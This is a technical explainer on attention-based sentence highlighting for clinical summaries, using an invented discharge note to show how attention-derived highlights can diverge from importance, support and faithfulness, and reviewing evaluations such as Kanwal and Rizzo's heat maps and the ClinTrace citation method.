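# Attention-based sentence highlighting as evidence for automated clinical summaries, and its limits

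## Clinical summaries, attention and the three things a highlight can claim

Clinical summarization software condenses the records of a hospital stay for a clinician to read. Some programs also show where the summary came from by colouring sentences in the records or linking each statement in the summary to a source sentence. A source sentence marked in either way is a highlight. The software can choose highlights using attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that set how much its representation of one word draws on its representation of another.

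The source is usually a discharge note, the document that records a hospital stay for whoever looks after the patient next. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith et al., 2026) lists the note's typical contents as the patient's details, diagnoses, an account of the stay, medications, allergies, test results and follow-up plans. Hospitals often call this document a "discharge summary", but this report calls it a note to distinguish it from the shorter text that software makes from it.

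Clinicians want hospital records shortened because there is more in them than anyone can read. "It's just too much for any human to process," the physician François Grolleau said in an article from Stanford University (2026), which piloted automated hospital summaries in 2025. About 80% of an electronic record is free text, according to the estimate Goldsmith and colleagues give, so a doctor can't look things up in it as in a table. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) also describes notes that have grown longer and more redundant, partly because overworked clinicians copy old passages forward without editing them.

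Software can shorten a note in two ways. To produce an extractive summary, a program scores every sentence in the note and copies the top few unchanged. Everything in the summary is therefore in the note, though a sentence can mislead without the ones around it. An abstractive summary is new text that a language model writes. The model can merge facts from several sentences, spell out abbreviations and drop repetition, but it can also state things that appear nowhere in the note. Generated sentences are also hard to trace to their source, whereas an extracted sentence can be found by searching the note for it.

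### An invented note

A short made-up discharge note will serve as the running example.

1. PMH: MS, AF.
2. 72-year-old woman admitted after a fall at home with a large scalp haematoma.
3. CT head: no intracranial haemorrhage.
4. Echo: moderate mitral stenosis, dilated left atrium.
5. Warfarin held; restart 5 mg daily on 12 May and check INR on 15 May.
6. Seen by physiotherapy and discharged home.

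"PMH" is past medical history and "AF" is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system, or for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The echo (an ultrasound scan of the heart) in sentence 4 makes mitral stenosis the obvious reading. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and the INR is the blood test that guides its dose.

Suppose a language model produces this summary: "72-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis and atrial fibrillation, admitted after a fall with a scalp haematoma. CT head showed no intracranial haemorrhage; echo showed moderate mitral stenosis. Discharged home." It reads well, but the model has wrongly expanded "MS" to "multiple sclerosis" and left out the plan to restart warfarin.

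### How often real summaries err

Both faults are plausible. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 answers that a model gave in African primary care. Reviewers found hallucinations (fabricated or clinically inaccurate content) in 50 of them, and 14 of those 50 involved misidentified drugs or wrongly expanded acronyms. In one, the model took "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean "female genital circumcision".

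*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams and colleagues, June 2025) is a common reference point for automated clinical summaries. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Of the summaries, 42% contained hallucinations, 47% omitted clinically relevant information, and a third had no errors. Most of the errors were minor, with a mean harm score of 0.57 out of 7. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so these results are a poor guide to what hospitals use now.

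The 2026 evaluations are more encouraging, although several tested GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, which date from 2024. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), a study from Ghent, is the closest to the invented example. In it, 31 clinicians checked GPT-4o's summaries of 30 discharge letters item by item and judged 78% of the content items correct and complete. Missing information was the most common error, and the medication section scored worst.

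Other hospitals tested a related task, in which the model drafts the discharge document itself from the patient's chart. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 GPT-4o drafts from April 2025 with the physicians' versions in Groningen. Both blinded reviewers trusted the physician's text in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. The model's drafts were as correct as the physicians' but less complete.

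*Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, November 2026) reached the opposite result. The Imperial College study covered 1,294 hospital stays and used GPT-4o mini. According to Imperial College London, doctors approved 92% of the model's drafts with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' own. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* that 26.2% of the model's summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'. The two hospitals asked their reviewers different questions, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable. Still, the Groningen and London results seem to differ more for the human texts than for the automated ones, and much of the disagreement is probably due to how well the doctors wrote.

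An August 2026 preprint reported a less favorable result for Epic IP Insights, a summarizing tool built into the electronic record. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues ran an automated detector over 671 of its summaries from a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 separate units of content, or about seven per summary. Some flags will be false alarms, since the researchers validated the final detector against physicians on only five summaries, where the two agreed on about 97% of units.

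Much of the spread in these numbers comes from what each team counted. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted errors by sentence and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% over 12,999 annotated sentences, figures that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* quotes. At that hallucination rate, a 20-sentence note would have about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one hallucination if errors fell independently.

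Most of these studies found more omissions than hallucinations. Stanford's pilot used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from August to October 2025. Physicians who commented on 100 of its drafts noted omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. The ten physicians in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also reported missing information more often than hallucinations, although one summary changed a patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis to "severe".

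Human editing doesn't reliably catch the rest. Small and colleagues gave resident physicians ten minutes with a patient's record and three minutes to correct either a GPT-4-based draft or a physician's text. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions. They judged that the physician's text had less invented content in 26% of comparisons, that the model's had less in 9.5%, and that the two didn't differ in the remainder. After the study, the team worked with Epic to attach citations to the facts in each draft so that a physician can check them against the clinical notes. Attention-based highlights are meant to allow the same check, using the model's internal numbers to select the sentence.

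### How attention works

Language models of this kind are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). Attention is the step that moves information between tokens.

Inside one attention head, the model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices that it learned in training. This gives the token a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a folder, and the value like the folder's contents. The head compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, turns the results into weights, and mixes the values in those proportions. For all tokens at once:

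Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √dₖ stops the scores from growing with dₖ. The softmax function replaces each score z with exp(z) and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so every weight lies between 0 and 1 and the weights in a row add up to 1.

In this simplified example, a model has written "72-year-old woman with" and is about to choose the next word. The query at "with" is (2, 0, 1, 1), and we consider only three tokens of the note. Because dₖ is 4, each score is the dot product of the query and a key, divided by √dₖ = 2.

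| Note token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | exp | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (2, 0) |
| AF | (1, 3, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 4) |
| warfarin | (0, 2, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The head's output is 0.665 × (2, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 4) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or about (1.42, 1.07). Two thirds of the weight falls on "MS", so a highlighter that used this head would colour sentence 1. The weights don't depend on the values. A different value vector for "MS" would change the output, perhaps enough to change the next word from "mitral" to "multiple", but its weight would still be 0.665.

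Real models have many attention heads in each layer, and each layer works on the output of the one before. BERT-base, a widely used model from 2018, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes roughly 38 million attention weights for a note of 512 tokens. To highlight sentences, someone has to decide which weights to keep and how to combine them into one score per sentence, as Neel Kanwal and Giuseppe Rizzo did in their method for discharge notes. Stacking layers also makes it less clear what a weight refers to. By a late layer, the vector at "MS" contains information from other tokens, so a large weight on it may partly reflect information from the fall or the echo.

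BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole text and lets every token draw on tokens both before and after it. A decoder writes text one token at a time, and each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. GPT models are decoders that hold the note and the growing summary in a single sequence, so a summary token can attend to tokens in the note. (Some older summarizers join an encoder to a decoder and give the decoder a separate set of weights, called cross-attention, for drawing on the source.) Because an encoder's weights connect the note's tokens to one another and not to a summary statement, they are most naturally used to rank the note's sentences. A decoder's weights connect each generated word to particular source words, which makes them candidates for tracing a statement to its source.

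### What a coloured sentence can mean

A clinician who sees a sentence in yellow can take the colour in three ways. The sentence may matter clinically and belong in a summary; that is a claim of importance. It may make a statement in the summary true, which is support. Or it may be what the model relied on when it wrote the statement, and a highlight that gets this right is faithful. Faithful is different from plausible, the word for an explanation that looks right to a human reader whether or not it reflects what the model did. (Some researchers highlight a note before a model reads it, to improve the summary, which is a different technique.)

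Even in a six-sentence note, one of the three claims can be true of a highlight when another is false. Sentence 5, the warfarin plan, is arguably the most important line in the note, because atrial fibrillation together with mitral stenosis carries a high risk of stroke, which warfarin lowers. Yet the sentence supports nothing in the summary, which has no statement about warfarin, and the model may not have used it when writing the summary. A tool that only links summary statements to their sources would never highlight it.

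A highlight could also link sentence 6 to the summary's last words, "Discharged home". The sentence fully supports those words, but it has little importance because most readers of a discharge note would assume the patient went home. The model also may not have used the sentence, since summaries end this way so often that a language model could produce the phrase from patterns in its training text. If the model still produced "Discharged home" when run again without sentence 6, that would be good evidence that the sentence wasn't needed.

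A highlight on the same sentence can also be faithful without showing support or importance. Suppose that removing the word "physiotherapy" from sentence 6 made the model write "mitral stenosis" instead of "multiple sclerosis". Then the model had relied on sentence 6 to expand "MS", presumably because physiotherapy often appears near multiple sclerosis in medical text. A highlight on sentence 6 beside "multiple sclerosis" would correctly show part of what the model relied on, although most clinicians would think it was a bug in the highlighter. The sentence would not support the diagnosis, and it would be no more important than before.

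A highlight on sentence 1 would look much better. A reader who clicks on "multiple sclerosis" and sees "MS" in yellow has good reason to move on, even though sentence 4 should have stopped them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes them more likely to do so.

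## Scoring and colouring the sentences of a discharge note

An extractive summary is made up of the highlighted sentences, so colouring a sentence marks it as important. The colour hardly indicates support, because the summary contains no newly written statements for a sentence to support.

*Attention-based clinical note summarization* (Kanwal and Rizzo, 2022) introduced the technique of ranking a discharge note's sentences by attention and showing the ranking as a heat map. Kanwal and Rizzo first posted the paper in April 2021, when BERT was still a natural choice of model.

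### From diagnosis codes to a heat map

Their notes came from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. MIMIC-III has tens of thousands of discharge notes but no short summaries of them, so a model can't learn to summarize from its examples. It does have codes for the stays from ICD-9, the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which hospitals used to record diagnoses and procedures, largely for billing. Kanwal and Rizzo fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) to predict a note's codes from its text. They expected the trained model to put its attention on clinically informative words, so that a program could then read off the attention weights.

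The program scores each sentence using the classification token, a special token that BERT places at the start of every input. The token's vector summarises the whole input rather than representing a word, and the model predicts the labels from it. Kanwal and Rizzo used the token's attention score in the first head of the last layer as the sentence's score. The program then keeps every sentence that scores above the note's average.

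For display, a quantile transform replaces each score with its rank, which spreads the scores evenly across the colour scale. The tool Neat-Vision then shows higher-ranked text in stronger colour.

In *Interpreting the output of Transformer-based architectures for text summarization*, a thesis that Rizzo supervised, Márquez (2023) specifies that BERT processes each sentence separately. A practical reason to do this is that BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and hospital records are often longer. Of the 5,147 intensive care records that Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020) used to predict deaths in *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, 2,842 exceeded this limit.

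### What copying guarantees

The program copies every sentence in the summary from the discharge note, so each sentence's source would be certain even if the program scored sentences at random instead of by attention. Copying also means that the method can't change "MS" to "multiple sclerosis".

Copying guarantees much less about the summary as a whole. *A Hybrid Hierarchical 1D-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Extractive Summarization* (Ather, Saif and colleagues, 2026) describes an extractive summarizer that scores sentences with other kinds of neural network layer instead of attention weights. On 500 hospital-course records, its automated score for support was 1.000, the maximum, as it has to be when every sentence is a copy. Its score for coverage of the clinical findings was only 0.146. That score probably understates coverage, since annotators who read ten of the summaries put the omission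 of important findings at 21%. But the same annotators judged only 87% of the retained findings to be correct, presumably because some sentences had lost the context that made them true.

Splitting a note into sentences can do this kind of damage before scoring starts. In *Attention-based Summarization Approach of Clinical Notes*, a thesis from the same group as Kanwal and Rizzo's paper, Saatov (2021) identifies wrong sentence boundaries as the main problem in preparing the notes and reports that many phrases were broken into two or more pieces. In the invented note, a break at the semicolon in sentence 5 would leave "Warfarin held" as its own sentence. A summary that included only those two words from the sentence would be verbatim, but a reader could conclude that the patient should stay off the drug.

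### What the evaluation measured

The harder question is whether the program picks the important sentences. Kanwal and Rizzo had no reference summaries to compare with, so they compared each summary with the note it came from, treating both as bags of words. Let P(w) be the share of the summary's words that are the word w, and Q(w) the same share in the note. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

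KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w) / Q(w))

with the sum running over the words of the summary. It is zero when the proportions match and grows as they drift apart. It also depends on direction: from the note to the summary, it becomes infinite as soon as the summary lacks one of the note's words, unless the program adjusts the counts. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by measuring P and Q each against their average, M = (P + Q)/2, and taking the mean of the two results.

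Over 100 notes, the attention method had a KL divergence of 0.795, against 0.80 for the nearest baseline, and a JS divergence of 0.405, against 0.408 (lower is better for both). The method beat older techniques by wider margins. Saatov gives 0.8916 and 0.4258 for a baseline that selects sentences by word frequency and part of speech. Kanwal and Rizzo also present one qualitative example, but they didn't test the highlights with clinicians.

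Even a large gap in divergence would say little about importance, because the measure mostly rewards length. Suppose a note has N words, all different, and an extract keeps n of them. Each kept word makes up 1/n of the summary and 1/N of the note, so it contributes (1/n) ln(N/n) to the sum. There are n such words, and the total is

KL = ln(N/n).

This result does not depend on which sentences the program kept. By this conversion, a divergence of 0.795 corresponds to keeping 45.2% of the note and 0.80 to keeping 44.9%. These percentages are rough because real notes repeat words, but a baseline that kept two or three more words in every thousand could plausibly have matched the program's score.

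The invented note has 49 words and very few repeats. An extract of sentences 1, 4 and 5 contains the ambiguous "MS", the echo result that explains it and the warfarin plan. It has 25 words and a KL divergence of 0.65. An extract of everything except sentence 5, the warfarin plan, has 34 words and a divergence of 0.35. By this measure, the second extract is much better, and the whole note is the best summary because its divergence is zero.

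Saatov also reports an average Jaccard similarity of 0.974, which is hard to reconcile with these divergences. The Jaccard similarity between two texts is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in at least one of them. For an extract, this is the fraction of the note's vocabulary that it keeps. An average of 0.974 would mean that the summaries kept about 97% of the vocabulary, which is too much for a summary. The divergences look more like those of an extract at most half the length of the note. Perhaps the program computed the two measures on different units, such as characters and words. Either way, the evaluation doesn't establish how much the method shortens a note or whether it keeps the right parts.

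### What the score depends on

Training the model to predict codes favours information about diagnoses and procedures, but a clinician who takes over the patient's care also needs information that no code records. Knowing that the patient takes warfarin might help to predict a code, but knowing the date of the next INR test won't. The group's text cleaning, as Saatov describes it, makes this worse. The program deletes any token without letters and reduces dates to the name of the month. Sentence 5 would reach the model as roughly "Warfarin held; restart mg daily on May and check INR on May", so the attention weights couldn't reflect the missing dose.

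Better code prediction doesn't seem to produce better summaries, at least by the group's own measure, KL divergence. Márquez fine-tuned a related model, RoBERTa, on non-clinical texts such as tweets and product reviews, and tracked its classification accuracy and the divergence of its summaries. Between training steps 100 and 650, accuracy rose from 0.631 to 0.905, but mean divergence got slightly worse, rising from 0.895 to 0.919. Either better classification didn't improve the choice of sentences, or divergence is too coarse a measure to show the improvement.

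The choice of head is arbitrary in a stronger sense, because the numbering of heads within a layer means nothing. BERT-base has 144 heads, which start from random values, and each layer adds its heads' contributions together. An engineer could swap the first and seventh heads of the last layer, along with the matching parts of the matrix that combines them, without changing any prediction. The highlights would change, however, because the program would now be reading a different head. *ConTextual* (2025), a method for shortening clinical notes before a language model summarizes them, avoids this arbitrary choice by combining all the heads in each layer and then all the layers, with more weight on the later ones. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens instead of whole sentences. But combining the heads doesn't show that the resulting score measures clinical importance.

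Encoding each sentence separately is probably the most serious weakness. BERT never receives the rest of the note, so a sentence's score can't depend on it. "Seen by physiotherapy and discharged home" would get the same score for a patient with a sprained ankle as for one who had been unable to walk the day before. Only the average that the program compares the score with changes from note to note. Likewise, the echo result in sentence 4 can't affect the score of "PMH: MS, AF."

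Separate encoding also ties the score to sentence length. Márquez calls the quantity the "aggregated attention score" of the classification token, which could refer to several calculations. If the program sums the weights in the classification token's row, every sentence scores 1, because each row adds up to 1. If it averages the row, a sentence of T tokens scores 1/T, which is 0.10 for ten tokens and 0.04 for 25, whatever the words are. If it instead sums the weights that all the tokens place on the classification token, and each weight is 0.3, the ten-token sentence scores 3 and the 25-token sentence scores 7.5. Real weights are less regular, but the scores still come from separate softmax calculations, so equal scores in two sentences don't represent equal shares of anything.

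Márquez also found direct signs that the score depends on the wrong things. The thesis uses SHAP, which hides tokens in different combinations to estimate how much each one raises or lowers a result. In the note that Márquez examined, the program selected every sentence even when a blank placeholder replaced all of its words. It rejected sentences only after some of the real words were restored. In one sentence, "and", a full stop and "nausea" pushed towards selection, while "symptoms" pushed against it. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model gave more sensible results: it rejected blank sentences, and medical terms such as "bronchial arteriogram" pushed towards selection. The particular BERT model may therefore be part of the problem, though a handful of examples is too few to be sure.

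The above-average rule would be flawed even if the scores were good. Unless all the scores in a note are equal, at least one is above the mean, so the program nearly always highlights something, even when nothing is worth highlighting. The number of sentences it selects depends on how the scores are distributed. If one sentence scores 0.9 and nine score 0.1, the mean is 0.18 and the summary has one sentence. If nine score 0.5 and one scores 0.1, the mean is 0.46 and the summary has nine.

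Ather and colleagues tested the cut-off using the same trained model and biomedical articles each time. They measured ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words between a summary and a reference.

| Rule | Average sentences kept | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the mean | 5.28 | 0.34 |
| Top five | 4.66 | 0.35 |
| Top three | 2.93 | 0.53 |
| Above the mean plus half a standard deviation | 3.20 | 0.66 |

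The plain mean did worst. The references were short extracts, which favours the stricter rules, and the scores weren't attention weights, so the size of the gap may not carry over to discharge notes. For the clinical records, Ather and colleagues dropped the adaptive rule and kept the top 30% of sentences.

### Colours that keep only the order

The quantile transform discards information that a reader would want. Take two notes of five sentences each. In note A the scores are almost identical, and in note B they are far apart. On a colour scale from 0 (palest) to 1 (darkest), a transform to evenly spaced ranks gives:

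| Rank of sentence | Score in note A | Score in note B | Colour in both notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.101 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.102 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.103 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.104 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Highest | 0.105 | 0.90 | 1 |

The two heat maps are identical, even though the top sentence scores 90 times as high as the bottom one in note B and only about 4% higher in note A. A comma could easily cause a 4% difference. The above-average rule doesn't distinguish the notes either. The means are 0.103 and 0.286, so the program keeps the top two sentences in both notes.

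Dark colour here means only that a sentence outranked others in the same note, though a clinician would naturally read it as strong evidence. Every note gets a darkest sentence, and about half of its sentences fall in the darker half of the scale. A fixed scale from 0 to 1 for all notes would leave note A uniformly pale, which is more accurate because the model gave its sentences nearly equal scores. The drawback is that many real notes might look almost blank, which is presumably the reason for spreading the scores. Printing the raw score beside the colour would at least let a reader notice the difference between a high rank and a high score.

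### Other clinical models that highlight by attention

An earlier model by Feng and colleagues scores sentences in the context of the patient's whole record. It also runs BERT on one sentence at a time, but then feeds the resulting sentence vectors into a second transformer that processes them together. A final attention layer scores the sentences with one softmax over all n of them, so the scores add up to 1 and their mean is exactly 1/n. The program highlights sentences above that mean, as Kanwal and Rizzo's does, but never more than the top tenth or more than 20 in all.

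The model was trained to predict sepsis or death in intensive care, so its highlights mark sentences that might bear on that prediction rather than sentences that belong in a summary. Feng and colleagues tested the highlights with a physician, who read them one by one and guessed whether each patient had died. The physician reached a conclusion in 98.5% of 255 records, usually after about four sentences, and was right in 82.7% of those. The guesses were much more accurate for survivors (96.3%) than for patients who died (69.2%). In a separate exercise, the physician rated 72.2% of the highlighted sentences, and 80% of the top four, as helpful for understanding the model's prediction of death or survival, which suggests that the order carried some information. But the researchers used only cases that the model had predicted correctly and did not compare the highlights with randomly chosen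 sentences, so the results overstate the highlights' usefulness by an unknown amount.

A model can also learn to score sentences without reference summaries by training on a different stand-in task. *Summarize without Direct Supervision*, a Stanford student project by Yeh, added an attention layer to ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on hospital notes, and trained the model to predict whether the patient would soon undergo a procedure. The summary was the top-scoring 10% of sentences. As with codes, the stand-in task determines which sentences count as important, so a sentence about a planned operation should score high, but one about an allergy may not.

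Attention is better suited to research that aims to assign codes. The models that *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) examines compute a separate weight for every token and every code. A highlight can therefore show which words count towards a particular code, such as the one for atrial fibrillation, whereas Kanwal and Rizzo's score combines all the codes into one number per sentence. Codes determine what a hospital is paid, and a human coder needs to see the evidence for each one. *The Anatomy of Evidence*, a 2025 study of such systems, could compare highlights with a dataset in which people had marked the evidence for each code, but it focused on whether the highlights are plausible, not whether they are faithful.

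*Structured Information Matters* (2025) colours text darker for higher weights and contrasts its concentrated highlights with those of an older model, PLM-ICD, whose attention was spread more evenly. Based on two cases, it treats the concentration as a sign of better explanations. A rank-based colour scale would have made the contrast much harder to see.

More recent work on attention has largely turned to summaries written by a language model. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), for example, traces generated sentences to their source. Systems that generate summaries still use sentence scoring to filter their input. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) scores each sentence of a note by the attention inside a decoder, keeps a fixed proportion of the highest-scoring sentences, and has a language model write the summary from them. Later stages look for unsupported statements and correct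 them.

Each sentence goes through the model alone, as in Márquez's account of the older method. For a sentence of T tokens and a layer of H heads, the published score is the sum of all the attention weights divided by HT. Each head has T rows of weights and each row adds up to 1, so the sum is always HT and every sentence scores 1. The formula as published therefore can't rank sentences, though the released code may well compute something else.

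The results don't strongly support the filter either. Piya and Beheshti report "mixed lexical effects" from the filter alone. On hospital notes, adding the correction stage raised BLEU-2, which measures word pairs shared with a reference summary, from 5.61 to 7.85, and they conclude that filtering the input isn't enough to control hallucinations. A filter can also do more harm than a heat map. A clinician can still read the warfarin plan if a heat map leaves it pale, but if a filter drops it, the language model never receives it and can't include it in the summary.

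## Tracing a generated summary back through the model's attention

The invented note contains neither "atrial fibrillation" nor "multiple sclerosis", so a reader who searches it for the summary's words can't tell a correct expansion from a wrong one. Unless the software links each summary sentence to its sources, a careful clinician has to reread the note, so the summary saves no time.

*LCDS* (2025), a system that drafts discharge summaries from hospital records, highlights the supporting sentences in the record when a reviewer clicks on a generated sentence. It links the two by having GPT-4o read the finished summary and return the identifiers of the supporting sentences. Attention could provide these links without a second reading, because a program can save the decoder's attention weights during generation and convert them into citations.

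### How ClinTrace picks a source

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cite-While-You-Generate*, developed such a method for clinical text, which they later named ClinTrace. It needs no extra training and works in six steps:

1. The program splits the source and the summary into sentences and records which tokens belong to each.
2. For each generated token t, it averages the attention weights A over all L layers and H heads, which gives every source token x a single number: āₜ(x) = (1/LH) Σ Aₜ(x).
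3. It assigns t to the source sentence that t attends to most.
4. The tokens of each summary sentence vote. If n of a sentence's T tokens point to the same source sentence, the program cites that source when n/T ≥ τ, where τ (tau) is a threshold between 0 and 1.
5. It computes a groundedness score, φ (phi), from the share of attention that the tokens place on their top source sentence.
6. It can withhold the summary sentences with the lowest scores.

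The opening sentence of the invented summary has ten content words: "72-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis and atrial fibrillation, admitted after a fall with a scalp haematoma." Suppose each content word is one token, the program ignores the small words, and the votes are as follows.

| Note sentence | Words that point to it | Share | Cited at τ = 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the fall) | 72-year-old, woman, admitted, fall, scalp, haematoma | 0.6 | Yes |
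| 1 ("PMH: MS, AF") | multiple, atrial, fibrillation | 0.3 | Yes |
| 4 (the echo) | sclerosis | 0.1 | No |

Both citations are reasonable, since most of the summary sentence comes from those two places. But the vote discarded the echo result, the only line that would have alerted a reader to the wrong diagnosis. Lowering τ to 0.1 would restore it, along with any other sentence that received a vote from a single stray token.

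The vote suits clinical text poorly because one short word often matters most. A dose or a "no" may be one token in ten, and at τ = 0.3 the program can't cite its source unless other tokens point there too. Repetition can also prevent a citation. If clinicians have copied the same finding into five places in the record and the tokens split evenly between the copies, each copy's share is 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the program cites none of them.

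Choosing a source sentence for each token is also harder than step 3 suggests. In the first version of the method, Yan and colleagues tried two rules on 256 text-only examples, using the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They measured F1, which combines the share of citations that are correct with the share of correct sources that the program cites (100 is perfect). F1 was 12.6 when they chose the sentence containing the most-attended source token, and 76.3 when they chose the sentence by majority vote among the three most-attended tokens.

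The weaker rule gave exactly the same F1 at thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. This would be unlikely if the votes were spread over several sentences, so nearly all the tokens in a summary sentence probably voted for the same place. The likely cause is an attention sink, a token that receives heavy attention whatever the model is writing. When three tokens vote instead of one, the other two can outvote a sink.

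The F1 of 76.3 is somewhat inflated because Yan and colleagues chose the settings on the same 256 examples they used to measure it. They used a τ of 0.16 for this model and 0.12 for another, LLaVA-NeXT, which reached an F1 of only 62.3. The current version gives no value for τ, so a hospital would have to tune it itself.

### How well the citations match

The current evaluation is much larger, with 3,265 samples that are either conversations between a doctor and a patient or radiology reports. For the reports, the task is to condense the detailed findings into an "impression", the short conclusion that other doctors read. None of the samples is a discharge note. Qwen3-8B, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical one, wrote the summaries. A third model, Claude Opus 4.6, provided the reference labels by picking out the source passages for each generated sentence.

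Text F1 was 92.2 and 88.5 in the two evaluations with Qwen3, and 97.2 and 94.1 with HuatuoGPT. These scores are high enough that averaged attention is unlikely to be just noise. ClinTrace appears adequate if a highlight only has to take the reader to the right part of a short document.

Discharge notes are a harder test because they are longer. One of the radiology examples that Yan and colleagues print has only four sentences. If only one is the true source, a program that cites all four has a precision of 25% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 40%. On a note of 100 sentences with one true source, citing every sentence would give an F1 of about 2%. Piya and Beheshti used hospital notes averaging 2,267 tokens, so a high score on short reports is weak evidence of how well ClinTrace would do on those notes.

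The labels also limit what the scores mean. Yan and colleagues told Claude to include a passage if the generated sentence "directly references, paraphrases, or depends on information in" it. Claude saw the source and the sentence, but nothing from inside the model that wrote it. A high F1 therefore means that the attention-based highlights mostly match the passages a careful reader would choose as the source of the content. This is evidence that the highlights are plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful, since the model might have written the same sentence without the highlighted passage. Yan and colleagues describe the evidence from attention as correlational rather than causal.

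### The right source for a wrong statement

Claude also judged whether the source supported each generated sentence fully, partially or not at all. Among the HuatuoGPT sentences for which ClinTrace had found the correct source, only 63% were fully supported. The other 37% contained something the source didn't back up, even though the highlight was correct.

One radiology report, for example, described fluid around both lungs that had decreased on the right and was unchanged on the left. Qwen3 condensed this to "Pleural effusions stable or decreased". Its attention was split between the two relevant sentences, and a highlighter could correctly mark both. But a doctor can no longer tell from the summary which side is improving. The link helps here only if the doctor follows it to the report and compares the wording.

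The corresponding figures for Qwen3 are hard to use. Yan and colleagues give support rates of 58% for correctly attributed sentences and 42% for the rest, but 62.2% overall. An overall rate must lie between the rates of its two groups, so the three numbers can't all describe the same sentences. The HuatuoGPT result doesn't have this problem.

### What the groundedness score measures

A correct citation doesn't guarantee that a statement is correct, but ClinTrace's groundedness score might still help detect errors. The score is based on the idea that attention should concentrate on a particular sentence when the model writes from the note, and spread out when the model invents a statement.

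Mean groundedness is only about 0.02, so the top source sentence gets roughly 2% of the attention on average. The rest goes to other source sentences, the instructions, the words already written and the attention sinks. The score can still help find suspicious sentences, because only the ranking matters for that. But nobody should show a clinician "2% grounded" as though it were the probability that the sentence is true.

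Token scores can also be combined into a sentence score in several ways. Suppose six of a summary sentence's ten tokens place 0.03 of their attention on their top source sentence and four place 0.005. The mean is 0.02, the minimum is 0.005 and the maximum is 0.03. The choice can change which sentences look suspicious, because a sentence with one invented word may have a normal mean but a very low minimum.

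Yan and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sentence gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ClinTrace got a useful 0.767 with HuatuoGPT but only 0.586 with Qwen3, which is barely better than guessing. It still found Qwen3's sources quite well, so good citations evidently don't imply good error detection.

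Even these figures slightly overstate performance, because Yan and colleagues report results from the best way of combining token scores for each model. With the plain mean, Qwen3's AUROC was only 0.518. A hospital wouldn't know which way to use until it had labelled some of its own summaries. The competing detectors did about as well as chance, so outperforming them is not a demanding test.

Two of the printed examples, both from Qwen3, also suggest that the score partly measures something other than support. In the first, a patient reports weight gain and infertility, and the doctor diagnoses acanthosis nigricans, a darkening of the skin. The second is the radiology report that describes fluid around the lungs and also mentions a PICC line (a long catheter).

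| Generated text, in order | φ | Claude's label |
|---|---|---|
| **Skin consultation** | | |
| Weight gain and infertility | 0.027 | Supported |
| A mole and warts | 0.023 | Partially supported |
| Acanthosis nigricans, with insulin resistance | 0.020 | Partially supported |
| Often linked to polycystic ovary syndrome | 0.016 | Unsupported |
| **Chest X-ray** | | |
| The heading "IMPRESSION:" | 0.035 | Unsupported |
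| Position of the PICC line | 0.033 | Supported |
| Effusions "stable or decreased" | 0.022 | Partially supported |
| Heart and nearby structures unchanged | 0.022 | Supported |

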